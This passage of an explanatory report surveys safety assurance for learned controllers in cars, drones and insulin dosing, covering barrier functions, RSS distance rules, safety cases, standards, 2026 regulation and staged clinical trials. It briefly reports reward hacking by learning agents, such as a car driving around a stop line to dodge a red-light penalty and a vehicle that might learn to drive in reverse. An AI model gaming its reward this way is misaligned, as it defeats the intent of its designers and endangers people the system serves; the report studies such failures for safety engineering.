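| 44 m | 4 m | 2 m/s | 0 |
| 42 m | 2 m | 1 m/s | −0.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | 0 | −1 m/s² |

If the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s² from 50 metres back, the filter reduces it to 1.5 m/s². As the car gets closer, the filter makes the car stop accelerating and then brake gently.

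The guarantee holds only for a valid barrier function, one for which some available action always satisfies the inequality. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) distinguishes such functions from candidates. The cruise-control function is only a candidate if the obstacle ahead can be a stationary truck. At 40 metres and 20 m/s, satisfying the inequality would require braking at 10 m/s², which is impossible for a car limited to 8 m/s². Ames and colleagues account for limited brakes by calculating the margin from a simulated emergency manoeuvre, much as the monitor of a backup controller does.

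### Mobileye's rules for keeping a distance

The best-known limits designed for road traffic come from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start by accepting that no car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. A car with traffic on all sides can't stop the others from hitting it. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), aims instead to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It formalises five rules:

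1. Never run into the car in front.
2. Leave other cars enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Do not force your way through just because you have priority.
4. Take extra care where something blocks the view.
5. Prevent a crash whenever you can do so without causing a different one.

For the first rule, the minimum safe distance between a rear car at speed v_r and a front car at speed v_f is

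d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here ρ is the rear car's response time and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. It then brakes by at least b_min, while the front car brakes by at most b_max.

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s. The response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The rear car travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres while responding, plus 0.25 metres because it may be accelerating. It is then going 21 m/s and needs 21² / 8 = 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

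When the gap gets shorter than this, the rear car must respond within half a second and then brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a rear car following this rule never hits the front car, because every dangerous period begins at a safe distance and the required response ends it without a crash. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for following distances with a theorem prover. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes using RSS as a backup controller, where a monitor triggers the required response when the distance becomes unsafe and returns control once it is safe again.

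The proof assumes a limit on how hard the front car can brake. If the car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops in 5 metres less. A rear car that started 40.4 metres behind and did only the minimum the rule requires would hit it at about 6 m/s. Assuming a higher limit makes the rule safer but less practical. With no limit, the safe distance in the example rises to 65 metres, the same as if the front car were already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say traffic could not flow normally under such a rule, and want regulators to set reasonable values.

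The rear car's brakes matter just as much. If worn tyres reduce its braking to 3 m/s², it needs a gap of 59 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) identifies this kind of variation as a major problem for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car that always allows for the worst road conditions can hardly drive normally when the road is good.

### Deploying a policy, falling back or rejecting it

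Limits on single actions leave open whether an operator should use a learned policy at all. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, propose a test for industrial plants with three possible results: deploy the policy, reject it, or abstain and use a conventional controller. It works as follows:

1. The operator writes a "deployment contract". It describes the conditions the policy must handle, sets the highest acceptable failure rate (5 percent in the experiments) and names a fallback controller.
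2. A search algorithm runs the policy in simulation, concentrating on conditions in which it is close to failing.
3. A neural network uses the results to produce a risk score, p̂, between 0 and 1.
4. The method adds a margin, q, based on how well such scores matched test results for 500 other policies.

The operator deploys the policy if its score p̂ plus the margin q is at most 0.05, rejects it if p̂ alone is above 0.05, and otherwise abstains and uses the fallback. With a margin of 0.02, for example, the operator deploys a policy that scores 0.02, abstains on one that scores 0.04, and rejects one that scores 0.07.

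To find q, the method gives each of the 500 policies an error of max(0, y − p̂), where y is 1 for an unsafe policy and 0 for a safe one. It then sets q to the 451st smallest error. If at least 50 unsafe policies had risk scores below 0.95, q exceeds 0.05 and the operator can't deploy anything. Choosing q this way keeps the chance that a new policy is both unsafe and deployed at or below 10 percent.

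That guarantee has two weaknesses. The 10 percent refers to all the policies assessed, so if the operator deployed only half of them, up to 20 percent of those in use could be unsafe. A policy also counts as safe even if it fails in 5 percent of the conditions. That failure rate may be tolerable in a paper mill, where a failure can mean a batch of the wrong thickness, but not in a car if a failure means a crash.

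Jang and colleagues tested the method on simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant. On average, 4.4 percent of the deployed policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6 percent for the best alternative. The method reached a definite decision on 88.6 percent of policies. Without the option to abstain, the unsafe share rose to 16.4 percent. By the same measure, conventional controllers had failure rates of 22.3 percent for a standard industrial design and 11.2 percent for a more cautious one. The fallback was a version of the more cautious controller with tighter limits.

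The results also depend on conditions matching the contract. When conditions differed from it by 30 percent, the unsafe share rose to 19.4 percent without regular recalibration and 9.2 percent with it. The proof requires that the new policy come from the same source as the 500 others, without selection, so it does not hold if a developer submits only the best of many training runs. Jang and colleagues say that their test should not replace certification for aircraft or medical devices.

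### Guarantees and assumptions

All these methods offer a real mathematical guarantee, but each guarantee depends on facts about the world that the mathematics can't establish.

| Method | What the proof guarantees | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained training | Expected cost stays below a threshold | Training succeeded, and real use resembles it |
| Shield | The agent never breaks the written rules | The surroundings behave as the model allows |
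| Backup controller | The system stays where a rescue is possible | The monitor reads the state correctly, and the manoeuvre works as predicted |
| Control barrier function | The safety margin never falls below zero | The function is valid, and the model of motion is accurate |
| RSS following distance | The car never hits the one ahead | Speeds, distances and both cars' braking are as stated |
| DEPLOY-RL | At most a 10 percent chance that a policy is unsafe and deployed | The simulator and contract match real use, and nobody selected the policy |

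A limit is also a specification, so it can be wrong in the same ways as a reward. The Tartu car avoided its red-light penalty by driving around the end of the stop line. A shield that only forbade crossing the line would have allowed the same manoeuvre. The simulated car that stopped permanently on the ramp would also have satisfied any rule against hitting the car ahead.

Defenders of fixed limits can reply that a limit only has to describe what must never happen, which is much easier than describing good driving. This argument is convincing for an aircraft that must not hit the ground, but less so at a junction, where the Tartu team could not find a general way to compute whether a car had given way.

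### Objects that the car misses or imagines

Most limits for cars use the same list of objects as the learned planner, so a car can't keep its distance from a truck that isn't on the list. Smaller errors also affect the limits. In the RSS example, if the front car is doing 18 m/s instead of the measured 20, the safe distance is about 45 metres instead of 40.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined perception errors in recordings of real traffic. In one scene, the perception software missed a vehicle directly ahead for 38 frames. Avoiding it by braking alone would have required a deceleration of at least 10 m/s², the highest value on the scale, although a gentle lane change would have been enough. In the same scene, the software reported an object that wasn't there for 24 frames. Braking for it would have required a deceleration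 of only 1.46 m/s² at any moment, but would have slowed the car by 17.5 m/s in total.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer that engineers can validate perception separately and use at least two independent systems to detect each object. If each system missed a dangerous object once in 100,000 hours, and their failures were unrelated, both would miss one in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. But fog or glare can affect several sensors at once. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) instead makes control barrier functions robust to errors in the estimated state. This can help when the car misjudges a distance, but not when it fails to detect the truck.

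### When an intervention is itself dangerous

A limit that intervenes too often can cause crashes, since a car that brakes hard for an object that isn't there may be hit from behind. To avoid false alarms, Uber made its test cars wait one second before emergency braking, which also delayed the response to real hazards. Rao and colleagues add that a separate filter can make a system jitter when the learned policy keeps pushing against the limit.

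One remedy is to train the policy to stay away from the limit. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) found that a backup controller could produce undesired actions or make the system perform much worse. Retraining the policy on the backup's interventions restored performance while keeping the system safe, even when the backup relied on a somewhat inaccurate model. This works when the backup intervenes often but correctly. If its interventions are wrong, the policy may learn the error too.

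A backup also needs a safe state to put the system in. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that a car can stop in a safe place and an aircraft can circle. But stopping safely depends on what is around the car. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and then dragged them while pulling over. Medical devices often have no comparable safe state. Switching off an insulin pump protects a patient from low blood sugar for a while, but someone with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill without insulin.

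Supporters of runtime limits increasingly combine them with other evidence of safety. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), testing finds the failures a monitor should detect and helps set its thresholds, while formal verification supplies the constraints it enforces. Someone still has to show that the assumptions behind testing, formal verification and monitoring hold where people will use the system, which is one purpose of a safety case.

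## The view that the whole system must be argued safe before release

Safety engineers want a developer to argue, before release, that the whole system is safe enough for a stated use, and to support each step of the argument with evidence. They start from the vehicle and its surroundings because a policy can't hurt anyone by itself. Whether its output leads to an injury also depends on the brakes, the sensors, the weather and the staff who maintain the car.

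Testing the learned part alone can miss dangerous errors. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes software that recognises a road sign correctly but misjudges where it is. A car on a motorway might then stop abruptly for a sign that applies only to vehicles taking the exit. Some errors can also be more dangerous than others that count equally in an accuracy score. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) points out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 matters less than misreading it as 70.

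The rest of the system can also make up for a weak component. In another of their examples, a pedestrian detector can't reach its required accuracy of 80 percent in every camera frame, so the car uses the majority result from several frames. If the detector were right 80 percent of the time in each frame and its errors were unrelated, the majority result from five frames would be right 94 percent of the time. But the errors are often related, since a pedestrian behind a parked van is probably hidden in all five frames.

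### Rating one fault in a game and in a car

A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. Carmakers rate hazards under ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, published in 2011 and revised in 2018. Engineers list the ways a vehicle could malfunction, combine each with a driving situation, and give the combination three ratings:

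- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (incredibly unlikely) to E4 (highly probable), and describes how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction could injure someone.
- Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control), and describes whether a driver could prevent the injury.

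Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D. If no rating is zero, an engineer can find the level by adding the three numbers. The highest ratings, S3, E4 and C3, add up to 10, which means level D. A total of 9 means C, 8 means B, and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose a policy sometimes accelerates towards a stopped vehicle. The ratings below are illustrative, because the standard leaves room for judgement.

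| Where the policy is used | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing game | S0 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | None |
| Nearly empty test track, driver ready to brake | S3 | E1 | C2 | Below A |
| City streets, attentive driver | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |
| City streets, no driver | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |

The software is the same in every row, but moving it from a game to a car changes severity, moving the car from the track to the city changes exposure, and removing the driver changes controllability.

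Exposure measures how often the car meets stopped vehicles, not how often the policy fails. A fault on one trip in a million therefore gets the same level as a fault on one trip in a hundred. This is useful when nobody knows the fault's rate, because engineers can still use the level to determine how much work they must put into preventing it. But the level doesn't show how many people the fault will injure in a large fleet.

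### Standards for systems that work as designed

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but nothing malfunctioned in the simulated car that stopped permanently on the ramp. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, or when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. Developers classify driving situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not, then search for unknown hazardous ones. KataGo's weakness to rings was analogous to an unknown hazardous situation until researchers trained an attacker to look for it.

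UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case for the whole product, including its maintenance, but doesn't set a maximum crash rate. It contains long lists of things that developers might overlook, and requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold once the vehicle is in use.

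ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts the two ISO standards to AI in road vehicles. It adds guidance on issues that don't arise with conventional software, such as whether the training data are good enough to meet the safety requirements.

### A small safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, and some medical device standards require them. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it, and evidence at the end of each branch. Paterson and colleagues explain that the diagram also records the assumptions and conditions under which each claim holds.

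The invented safety case below uses the following-distance rule from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Its claim is that a robotaxi driving at up to 20 m/s on dry city streets won't hit the car ahead. The argument is that the robotaxi always keeps the distance the rule requires, and that this is enough to avoid a collision if five narrower claims are true.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
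|---|---|---|
| The required distance prevents a collision | A mathematical proof, checked by computer | The proof depends on the claims below |
| The robotaxi detects the car ahead and measures its speed correctly | Tests on recorded traffic, two separate sensor systems | Glare could affect both systems |
| The robotaxi can brake at 4 m/s² or more | A brake test at every service | Tyres wear between services |
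| The car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | Measurements of ordinary traffic | Some cars can brake harder |
| The street is dry | A rain sensor and weather reports | A burst pipe can wet a single street |

The proof is the strongest evidence in the table, but it can't make up for a weak claim elsewhere. An operator can see from the last column what to work on next, such as testing the brakes more often.

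### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins and colleagues work at the University of York, and their method, AMLAS, builds a safety case for a learned component while developers are still building the component. Their main example is a pedestrian detector:

1. Set the scope. Engineers work out what the component must do for the whole car to be safe, such as locating anyone on or near a crossing from 50 metres away.
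2. Turn this into requirements that developers can test. The detector might have to place a pedestrian within 5 pixels of the true position, in every kind of light in which the car will drive.
3. Specify and collect the data. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In a medical example, 93.6 percent of the patients in the training data for a kidney-disease model were male, although doctors would use it for women too.
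4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Verify it independently, using data that the developers have never seen. Otherwise they might fix those particular examples instead of the underlying weakness.
6. Install it in the car and keep checking the assumptions. If the detector is only for daylight, the car has to measure the light and hand control back to a person when it gets dark.

Each stage adds a part to the argument, and a failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for a learned pedestrian-braking component and counts 34 pieces of evidence from the process. All of this evidence is for one component, and AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the rest of the car as given.

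### A delivery vehicle that passed its developers' tests

Hawkins and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own data as it acts, so there is no fixed dataset to inspect. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the datasets of stage 3 with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. The developers don't see the verification plan while building the system. Other researchers have applied AMLAS to a policy for treating sepsis.

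Imrie and colleagues tried their version on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out. The simulator placed the vehicle, the goal, an obstacle and several unsafe zones at random. The vehicle earned points for getting closer to the goal and lost 10 points for hitting the obstacle and 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone. The developers ran 1,000 tests. A verification team then ran 500 tests of the same kind, plus 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

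| Result | Requirement | Developers' tests | Verification, random starts | Verification, near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions that hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three requirements until the verification team chose a difficult starting position, from which it missed two. Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to stage 3 and revising the plans.

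The evidence on reaching the goal is weaker than it looks in the table. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58 percent would have about an 8 percent chance of scoring at least 60.2 percent in 1,000 tests, so the developers' pass could have been due to chance. The failure near the obstacle could have been too, since a vehicle with a true success rate of 60 percent would do that badly in about one in four sets of 250 tests.

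The requirement on unsafe zones was supposed to limit the time spent in them on every mission, because about 20 steps there could put the cargo at substantial risk, but both teams reported averages. As with the training constraints that Rao and colleagues criticised, the average can be acceptable even when single missions go far over the limit.

Imrie and colleagues also want the final stage to include a check for reward hacking. For example, the vehicle might have learned to drive everywhere in reverse. This would earn full reward but could damage the cargo, depending on how the vehicle carries it. Testing the navigation policy alone would not reveal the problem, because the policy has no information about the cargo.

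### What RL-STPA found in a drone

AMLAS relies on engineers having already identified the hazards. They can do this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. STPA treats an accident as a failure to keep a system under control, which can happen even if no part breaks. Engineers name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, then ask whether each control action could create a hazard if it is missing, happens when it shouldn't, comes at the wrong time, lasts too long, or stops too soon.

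Analyzing a system part by part is difficult with a neural network, which has no separate parts for steering, avoiding obstacles and landing. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) instead train the policy as a whole but test it on one phase of its mission at a time. They introduce disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and slow motors in each phase, look for unsafe actions, and use what they find to change the reward or the training conditions before repeating the analysis.

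The approach was tested on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The drone had to stay at least 0.25 metres from any obstacle, and it flew around a single tree 20 times at each wind speed. It succeeded every time in still air and at 2.25 m/s, 95 percent of the time at 4.5 m/s, 55 percent at 9 m/s and 40 percent at 18 m/s. With a cluster of three trees, it succeeded 90 percent of the time even without wind. The most common fault was a correction of the wrong size.

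The drone also came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree in still air, where its success rate was 100 percent. In the terms of the analysis, it entered a hazardous state without suffering a loss, so the success rate alone did not show the hazard.

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, as long as the obstacles are like those in training. Their results don't support this, because the drone flew closer than its minimum distance even in the easiest condition and failed once in 20 flights at 4.5 m/s. Even 20 successes in a row would be weak evidence, since a drone that fails on 14 percent of flights has about a 5 percent chance of completing 20 without a failure. The researchers responded by adding stronger winds to the training and a penalty for flying too close, but left the results for a later paper. They acknowledge that their method isn't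 guaranteed to find every hazard.

### How safe a car has to be

A safety case needs a criterion for "safe enough". Three are in use for cars: being safer than the average human driver, being free of unreasonable risk, and being as safe as a careful and competent driver.

The average human crash rate is the easiest to measure, because governments count crashes. But it includes people who drive drunk, tired or while looking at a phone. Suppose they account for a tenth of driving and crash ten times as often as everyone else. The average crash rate is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times that of a careful driver. If the average is one crash in 800,000 km, a careful driver has one in about 1.5 million km. A robotaxi could therefore beat the average while crashing nearly twice as often as a careful driver. It could also beat the average by avoiding many minor collisions, even if it were worse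 than people at noticing cyclists.

For this reason, the UK government chose as its standard the careful and competent driver, whom it describes as safer than the average human driver. This standard is also better for judging single situations. The Tartu car that drove around the end of a stop line to enter on red fails it whatever its crash rate, because no careful driver would do that. But nobody keeps crash statistics for careful drivers alone, so a regulator has to judge how one would have behaved.

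"No unreasonable risk" is the most flexible and least definite criterion. It can cover situations that a human driver never faces, such as a software update that reaches a whole fleet overnight, but people have to decide what is reasonable. The criteria can be combined, as they are in the recent laws.

### The law in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a car must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer must have an audited system for managing safety throughout the car's life, show that its simulators are credible, and monitor and report on the cars after release.

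Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the safety case as the centre of the draft. The manufacturer must also state the conditions in which the car may drive itself, such as road types, speed limits and weather. The draft requires that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision", but sets no numerical thresholds. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, a motoring federation, welcomed the rules as a beginning but warned against treating them as definitive proof that the technology works.

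There are two sets of rules because there are two treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, countries approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives these countries six months from 30 July to object to the regulation, which will fail if more than a fifth of them do. It therefore can't come into force before late January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. The other treaty, from 1998, includes the United States and lets each government decide how much of the text to put into its own law.

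Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 but doesn't yet have all the rules needed to apply it. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its makers intend it to drive itself and it can do so safely and legally. The government will use a statement of safety principles to help judge this. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that the principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and for roads that are safer with the cars than without them. The second aim matters because a car could drive carefully and still make the roads less safe, for instance by stopping where other drivers don't expect it. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final version to go before Parliament in 2027. A pilot programme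 began in May 2026.

In the European Union, an authority must test and approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, and the EU has adopted its own detailed regulation on automated driving. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator mostly acts afterwards, for example through recalls. In March 2026, Sidley found no federal regulation specific to automated driving. A bill introduced that February, the SELF DRIVE Act, would replace the differing state rules with a federal framework. Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. One obstacle is that federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, but the strength of a safety case is a matter of judgement.

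### Developers who argue their own case

A developer arguing that its car is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and may explain away contrary evidence. The company has money at stake, and its engineers know the system so well that its assumptions may seem obvious to them. The drone study suggests that good intentions don't prevent this bias. Senczyszyn and colleagues were looking for hazards and found that the drone broke their own distance limit in still air, yet they judged it safe in those conditions.

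Defenders of safety cases answer that someone other than the developers should check them. AMLAS provides for this by keeping the verification tests from the developers, and the verification team caught the delivery vehicle's weakness near the obstacle. But the two teams may share an employer and a launch date, so a regulator has reason to want outside assessors as well.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB (2019), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, criticised Uber's safety culture. It recommended that anyone testing automated cars on public roads be required to send the federal regulator a safety self-assessment, and that the regulator evaluate these reports continually. It also urged Arizona to have experts review each company's plan for managing risk before granting a permit. These recommendations were about testing, but the same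 reasoning applies more strongly to release, when there is no longer a driver to take over.

The UN rules require periodic internal and external audits. Under the draft that Sidley analysed, authorities may also demand demonstrations or extra tests. This lets assessors look beyond the evidence the company selected, but they can still miss hazards, especially if they start from the company's own list of hazards.

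Monitoring after release can correct some of these mistakes, because it tests the claims against events that neither the developer nor the assessor chose. In the safety case above, the operator could record every time a car ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s². One such record would disprove the assumption that cars never brake that hard, even if nobody was hurt. A drone operator could learn as much from a log of distances to trees. Monitoring finds false claims much faster than waiting for crashes does, but only claims that somebody thought to measure. It also starts after the public is exposed, so the harm a false claim can do before anyone notices depends on how many vehicles the company releases at once.

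## The view that release should proceed in small supervised stages

Medical researchers assume that they cannot predict everything a treatment will do to people. A new drug goes from the laboratory to animals, then to a few volunteers, then to hundreds or thousands of patients, and its developers use the results of each stage to justify the next. Supporters of staged release want the same for learned systems. A safety case can be wrong, as the drone's was, so they try to limit how many people a mistake can affect before someone notices it.

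Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that developers of medical AI can't fully establish its safety before doctors start using it. One reason is that electronic records leave out relevant information, such as parts of a patient's fluid balance. The AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, could therefore advise more fluid when any doctor can see that the patient already has too much.

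### From hospital records to 16 patients

One reinforcement learning policy for setting hospital patients' insulin doses has gone through several of these stages. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used the records of 12,981 people treated in Shanghai. They first built a neural network that predicts how a patient's blood glucose will respond to a dose, then trained the policy on this model instead of on patients. The model's predictions were off by 2.1 mmol/L on average, a large error for a target range of 3.9 to 10.0, so the researchers also trained the policy to stay close to the doses that doctors had given.

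Unlike the cost-based rewards in the earlier insulin experiments, this reward scored blood glucose directly, from −1 to 1. But every reading below 3.9 mmol/L scored −1. A reading of 3.8, which a patient can usually correct with a glass of juice, scored the same as a reading of 2.0, which can cause a seizure, so the reward did not train the policy to favor a mild episode over a dangerous one.

The team then tested the policy in four stages.

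| Stage | Patients | Role of the doctors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases, a hospital that had supplied training data | 40 | Three specialists set reference doses for comparison with those of the policy and 15 other doctors | Average error of 1.18 units for the policy, 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones |
| Past cases, a different hospital | 45 | Specialists compared the policy's plans with the real ones without knowing which was which | They preferred the policy's plan in about 65% of comparisons |
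| Live use on a ward | 20 | Specialists at the bedside decided whether to use each plan | They adopted 77.5% at the second review |
| Clinical trial | 16 | The doctor in charge confirmed the doses twice a day | Doctors adopted 90.2% of recommendations |

In the trial, doctors chose each patient's starting doses, and the policy adjusted them for up to five days. Doctors could reject any recommendation. Staff measured blood glucose seven times a day, served standard meals and left the patients' other diabetes drugs unchanged. The trial excluded pregnant women, people awaiting surgery and people with ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by a lack of insulin.

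Average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 mmol/L in the last 24 hours, and time in the target range rose from 61.4 to 85.5 percent. Time below the range barely changed, from 1.2 to 1.3 percent, and nobody had severe low blood sugar.

There was no comparison group, so we can't tell from these figures whether the policy did better than a doctor would have. The policy lowered average glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, the same reduction the researchers had assumed for doctors adjusting insulin themselves when they calculated how many patients they needed. The results also depended on the doctors' decisions, since they turned down about one recommendation in ten, and nobody knows what those doses would have done.

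### Larger trials since

A larger trial involving the same hospital had a proper comparison group. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to insulin doses recommended by software or chosen by senior specialists. Over five days, the software group spent 76.4 percent of the time with blood sugar in the target range, compared with 73.6 percent for the specialists' group. The researchers had decided beforehand to consider the software no worse than the specialists if they could rule out a shortfall of more than 6 percentage points. The software met this standard, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better. Neither group had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

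However, the insulin-dosing software did not use reinforcement learning. *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees, trained on hospital records to set doses. A model of this kind has no reward to maximise, so its training does not push it towards unusual doses that score well. Its good results are therefore only weak evidence about how a policy trained by reinforcement learning would behave.

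Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched for randomised trials of any kind of AI-assisted insulin dosing up to July 2026 and found seven. None reported an increase in serious harm, but most were small or short. In one, six participants spent a week on a neural network that imitated an existing control formula. More trials are coming, including one in Guangzhou that is intended to enrol 400 hospital patients and compare a neural network's doses with doctors', according to FindATrial's *AI-guided insulin dosing for hospitalized adults with type 2 diabetes*. Reinforcement learning is still mostly at the first stage. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) reports tests of a new reinforcement learning controller on 20 simulated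 patients.

### How an automatic insulin pump reaches the market

The Shanghai doctors had time to check each dose. An automated insulin delivery system reads a glucose sensor and adjusts a pump every few minutes, day and night, so no doctor can approve its decisions one by one. Its developers have to rely on limits, alarms and careful testing instead.

The first tests usually use simulated patients. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials. It contains 300 virtual patients (100 children, 100 adolescents and 100 adults) and can simulate a day of treatment in under two seconds. *Diabetes Technology* (2012), a review of the field, warns that a controller that does well in the simulator may still do badly in people. The simulator is most useful for ruling out poor designs and testing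 extreme situations.

*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* notes that the 2008 and 2013 versions also ignored changes in insulin sensitivity over the day, which every patient experiences, so the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and at dinner. A later version corrected this, but for years a controller could pass the accepted test without having to handle the rise in blood sugar that many people have before waking.

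The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the Omnipod 5, an automated insulin pump for type 1 diabetes, describes the testing that followed simulation. The company first tried the system on 36 people for two weeks. Sixteen of them spent the first two days in a supervised hotel or rented house, and the other 20 could start only after all 16 had finished those two days. Staff received remote alerts throughout. Everyone spent about three days at each of three relatively high glucose targets, where the system gives less insulin.

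After this, 240 people used the pump at home for 13 weeks. Time in the target range rose from 52.5 percent on their usual treatment to 68.0 percent on the pump in children, and from 64.7 to 73.9 percent in adolescents and adults. Three people had severe low blood sugar, which the summary lists as unrelated to the device. One person had ketoacidosis, possibly related to the device, after a suspected failure where the insulin enters the body.

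The Omnipod 5 also has a fixed limit of the kind control engineers favour. If it receives no sensor readings for 20 minutes, it gives no more than a preprogrammed background dose. This avoids the danger of switching the pump off completely.

FDA allowed the first controller of this type, Tandem's Control-IQ, in December 2019 and wrote rules for later ones. A later product can use a shorter route, called 510(k), if its maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires clinical data from the people who will use the device, a study showing that they can operate it safely, and evidence that it stays safe when it loses contact with the sensor or pump. The controller must also record its commands, faults and alarms. FDA can require the maker to keep collecting data after release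 to look for rare harms.

### When the software changes after clearance

A trial tests one version of the software. If the company then retrains the controller, patients receive a version that has not been through the stages. US rules therefore generally require a new application for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Review can take months. The FDA received an application for a new clearance of the Omnipod 5 algorithm in June 2025 and granted it in December (FDA, 2025).

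A law passed in December 2022 added a second route. A company can submit a "predetermined change control plan" describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test and install them, and what risks they could bring. Once FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. FDA completed its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024, and both routes were open in 2026.

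These plans suit a model that its maker wants to retrain on new patients from time to time, but they depend on tests written before anyone has seen the new version. Pan and colleagues found that an agent's behaviour can worsen suddenly when its network grows, even as its score on the proxy improves. A plan that only checks whether the new version scores at least as well as the old one could approve such a change. For large changes, repeating some of the supervised stages seems safer.

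### Surgical robots

Autonomous surgery is at an earlier stage than insulin dosing. In 2020, Habli and colleagues noted that surgeons directly controlled the robots that hospitals used. In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that their robot STAR had sewn together the cut ends of intestines in live pigs, after an operator chose among plans the robot had generated. In 2025, a second robot from the same university clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight gallbladders without human help.

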